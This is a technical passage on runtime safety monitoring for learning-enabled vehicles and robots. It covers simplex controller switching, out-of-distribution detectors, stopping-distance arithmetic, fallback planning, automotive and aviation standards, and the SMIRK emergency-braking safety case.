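The 2021 experiment used a version of the simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

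The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For a pendulum balanced upright, Nesti and colleagues used a calculated range of angles and speeds from which the safe controller will bring it back to balance. For a small rover, where the calculation is much harder, they set limits on measures such as speed and distance from obstacles.

Both monitors check what the machine is doing, not whether its camera images are familiar. Nesti and colleagues leave OOD detection to future work. An OOD detector could warn earlier, because it can respond to heavy rain before the car starts to drift out of its lane. But it can't determine whether the safe controller can still recover, so a car would probably need both kinds of monitor.

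The design also lets the safe controller take over if the neural network misses a deadline. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer between several operating systems, keeps the network separate from the monitor and the safe controller.

In a car, the hardest part is finding a safe controller that doesn't need the failing sensor. Even braking in a straight line requires some knowledge of where the lane goes and who is behind. If both controllers depend on the same rain-covered camera, switching between them achieves little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, also warns that a shared sensing failure can disable the fallback. In the 2021 experiment, the simulator's autopilot did not depend on the failing sensor.

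### When to switch back

If the network regains control as soon as the score drops below the alarm threshold, a score that hovers near the threshold will make the car switch back and forth between the network and the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses a lower threshold for switching back. For example, the safe controller might take over when the CARLA detector's cumulative sum rises above 100 and return control only when the sum falls below 20.

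That rule conflicts with Cai and Koutsoukos's advice to reset the sum to zero after an alarm, because the reset sum would immediately be below 20. An engineer could instead set a dwell time, a minimum period before the next switch. But in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a wheeled robot stayed safe but performed less well because of strict switching conditions and a cautious dwell time.

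The switch itself can also cause a jolt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes sending the machine a weighted mixture of the two commands,

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

where u₁ comes from the high-performance controller and u₂ from the safe one. The ordinary simplex scheme jumps from weights of 1 and 0 to weights of 0 and 1, and blending allows values in between. This seems sensible when the commands are similar. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it.

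### How far the car travels before it stops

Yuhas and colleagues point out that a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds and 28 metres in one second. A typical detector's response time is closer to 100 milliseconds and its detection delay is closer to one second, so the delay matters much more.

The 2021 detector needed 74 milliseconds per image and raised the alarm after 12.6 images on average, or 0.97 seconds. Braking then adds a distance of v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is deceleration. The table assumes a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, and brakes that act immediately.

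| Speed | Detection delay | Response time | Braking, dry | Braking, wet | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 13 m | 1 m | 14 m | 24 m | 39 m |
| 100 km/h | 27 m | 2 m | 55 m | 96 m | 125 m |
| 130 km/h | 35 m | 3 m | 93 m | 163 m | 201 m |

At 100 kilometres an hour, halving the response time shortens the stopping distance by 1 metre, and halving the detection delay shortens it by 13. Driving at 90 instead of 100 shortens it by 21 metres on a wet road, so it may be worth slowing slightly at a weak sign of unfamiliar conditions, before the evidence justifies a full alarm. The response time still has to be short enough for the detector to keep up with the camera.

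If the car must hand over to a person, it travels another 28 metres at 100 kilometres an hour for every second that person needs to take control. Meanwhile, it still relies on a network that the detector has just flagged as unreliable, unless the safe controller takes over first.

A falling robot has even less time. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a separate balancing controller. In simulation, under the hardest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall, so an alarm that needs a second of camera images would come too late.

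### Preparing the fallback in advance

A fixed response such as "land immediately" can be dangerous if there are people below. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, present FORTRESS, a system that plans a way out after a separate monitor raises an alarm. It does the slow part of the reasoning beforehand:

1. During normal operation, an image-text model marks places where the robot could go, such as flat roofs for a drone, and the system stores their positions.
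2. A language model lists kinds of danger to expect, such as high temperatures or people nearby.
3. The system converts descriptions of places and dangers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It treats a place as unsafe if its description is unusually close to a danger, compared with descriptions of places known to be safe.
4. After an alarm, a planner looks for a path to a stored place that avoids both obstacles and unsafe areas. If it finds none, it tries another place.

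On a drone with a Jetson Nano, marking the places took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the planner took 1.28 seconds on average. A drone can hover while it waits, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 36 metres in those 1.3 seconds, so it would have to start braking before it had a plan.

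The safety check's performance depended on the embedding model. Ganai and colleagues tested it on data from a walking robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe but a person on a ladder was not. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe descriptions, was 0.90 with one embedding model but 0.73 and 0.66 with two others. Asking slow language models directly gave between 0.64 and 0.87. The drone got its position from an external motion-capture system, so its flights did not test what happens when unfamiliar conditions make a robot lose track of its position.

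FORTRESS works without identifying what caused the alarm. The dangers it checks for may be unrelated to the cause, since a drone with a failing camera still has to avoid a burning roof. Knowing the surroundings may be more useful for choosing where to go than knowing whether rain or brightness set off the detector.

After some failures, the machine should retry instead of escaping. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports on a real robot that packed reels and had predefined recovery actions. Its monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials, and the monitor had no false triggers. Failures in carrying out a task are probably easier to define and correct than failures caused by an unfamiliar street.

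### When stopping costs more than it saves

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed order of fallbacks: brake, reverse to the last position where a safe action was available, search for a new plan, and finally ask a human to take over remotely. It recommends reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it uses each fallback, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is not useful.

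In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular intervals, then restarted from those states 128,340 times to try different responses. For one control network under altered conditions, 14 of 66 failed attempts had a moment from which simply continuing had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. Allowing a scripted recovery as well raised the count to 34. In other conditions, the same recovery script reduced the chance of success.

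They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. If a share p of attempts fails, the limit is

f* = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (extra cost per false alarm).

Suppose one attempt in ten fails, stopping a failing attempt early saves the equivalent of 0.3 resets, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.5. Then f* is about 2.2 percent. In the experiments, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent. None of the real monitors beat the policy of never intervening in any of 15 comparisons, although most had scored well on ordinary measures of detection.

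This doesn't mean that cars should ignore their alarms. Every failure in these experiments was a task that ran out of time, so stopping early could save only time. If each failure were a collision as bad as 100 resets, the same formula would give a limit above 100 percent, and stopping would be worthwhile however many false alarms there were. The formula also assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a motorway. An engineer therefore needs to decide what the machine will do, and how bad a mistake would be, before choosing an alarm threshold.

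### What standards and regulators require

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A steering network that misjudges a rainy street has not malfunctioned in this sense, because its hardware and software are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this one, which arise from the limits of the intended function.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines the process in the draft of ISO 21448. The manufacturer identifies conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and changes the design if the risk is unacceptable. It then tests the known dangerous scenarios and searches for unknown ones until the remaining risk is small enough. The draft does not cover deliberate attacks. The manufacturer could add an OOD detector to handle a known trigger such as heavy rain, and recorded alarms could help to reveal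 unknown triggers. But the draft leaves the manufacturer to decide what rate of missed detections is acceptable, how to collect the evidence, and how to argue that it is sufficient.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Before it appeared, Borg and colleagues expected that manufacturers would need a solid safety argument to show compliance. The specification can't supply that argument for a particular detector, because the argument must include evidence from the conditions in which the car will drive.

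The rules for AI in aviation are not yet final. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to the regulations for each area of aviation.

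In a paper for a regional meeting of aviation authorities, EASA says developers need evidence, including robustness testing and performance monitoring, that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain. Performance monitoring could mean checking every image in flight or tracking a fleet's errors over months, so it doesn't necessarily require an OOD detector. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) adds that EASA's approach depends on defining the operational domain, but gives developers no further guidance on how to do so.

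Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims are valid only inside the declared domain, and they see OOD detection as the way to find out when a system has left it. A detector can do this only approximately, because the declared domain can differ from the training distribution.

### A safety case that relies on an OOD detector

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians on country roads. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation, from safety requirements to a log of known errors.

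SMIRK's radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds that part of the image, much as a VAE would. If the rebuilt version differs greatly from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unlike the pedestrians in its training data and does not brake.

In SMIRK, an OOD verdict prevents emergency braking instead of triggering it. Borg and colleagues chose this because they considered needless emergency braking especially hard for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. This argument is reasonable when the car has an attentive driver, but it would not hold without one.

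The detector was necessary to meet the requirement of at most 0.1 percent false detections per image within 80 metres. These are the results on 158,066 independent test images:

| | Without the OOD detector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

False detections fell by 93 percent, but missed pedestrians became 14 times as common. SMIRK still met its requirements, which allowed it to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

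Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in the test data. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the detector probably rejected the worker because he looked different from them. The detector is meant to reject unfamiliar inputs, but as a result SMIRK would not have braked for him in those images.

SMIRK also switches off the detector for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently, so a single wrong rejection could leave a pedestrian unprotected for the rest of the approach.

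In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for simple shapes such as cones or cubes. Those shapes were the only unfamiliar objects in the tests, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contained very little variety for the system to reject. The case gives no evidence about how SMIRK would respond to an animal, a fallen branch or a pedestrian carrying an umbrella.
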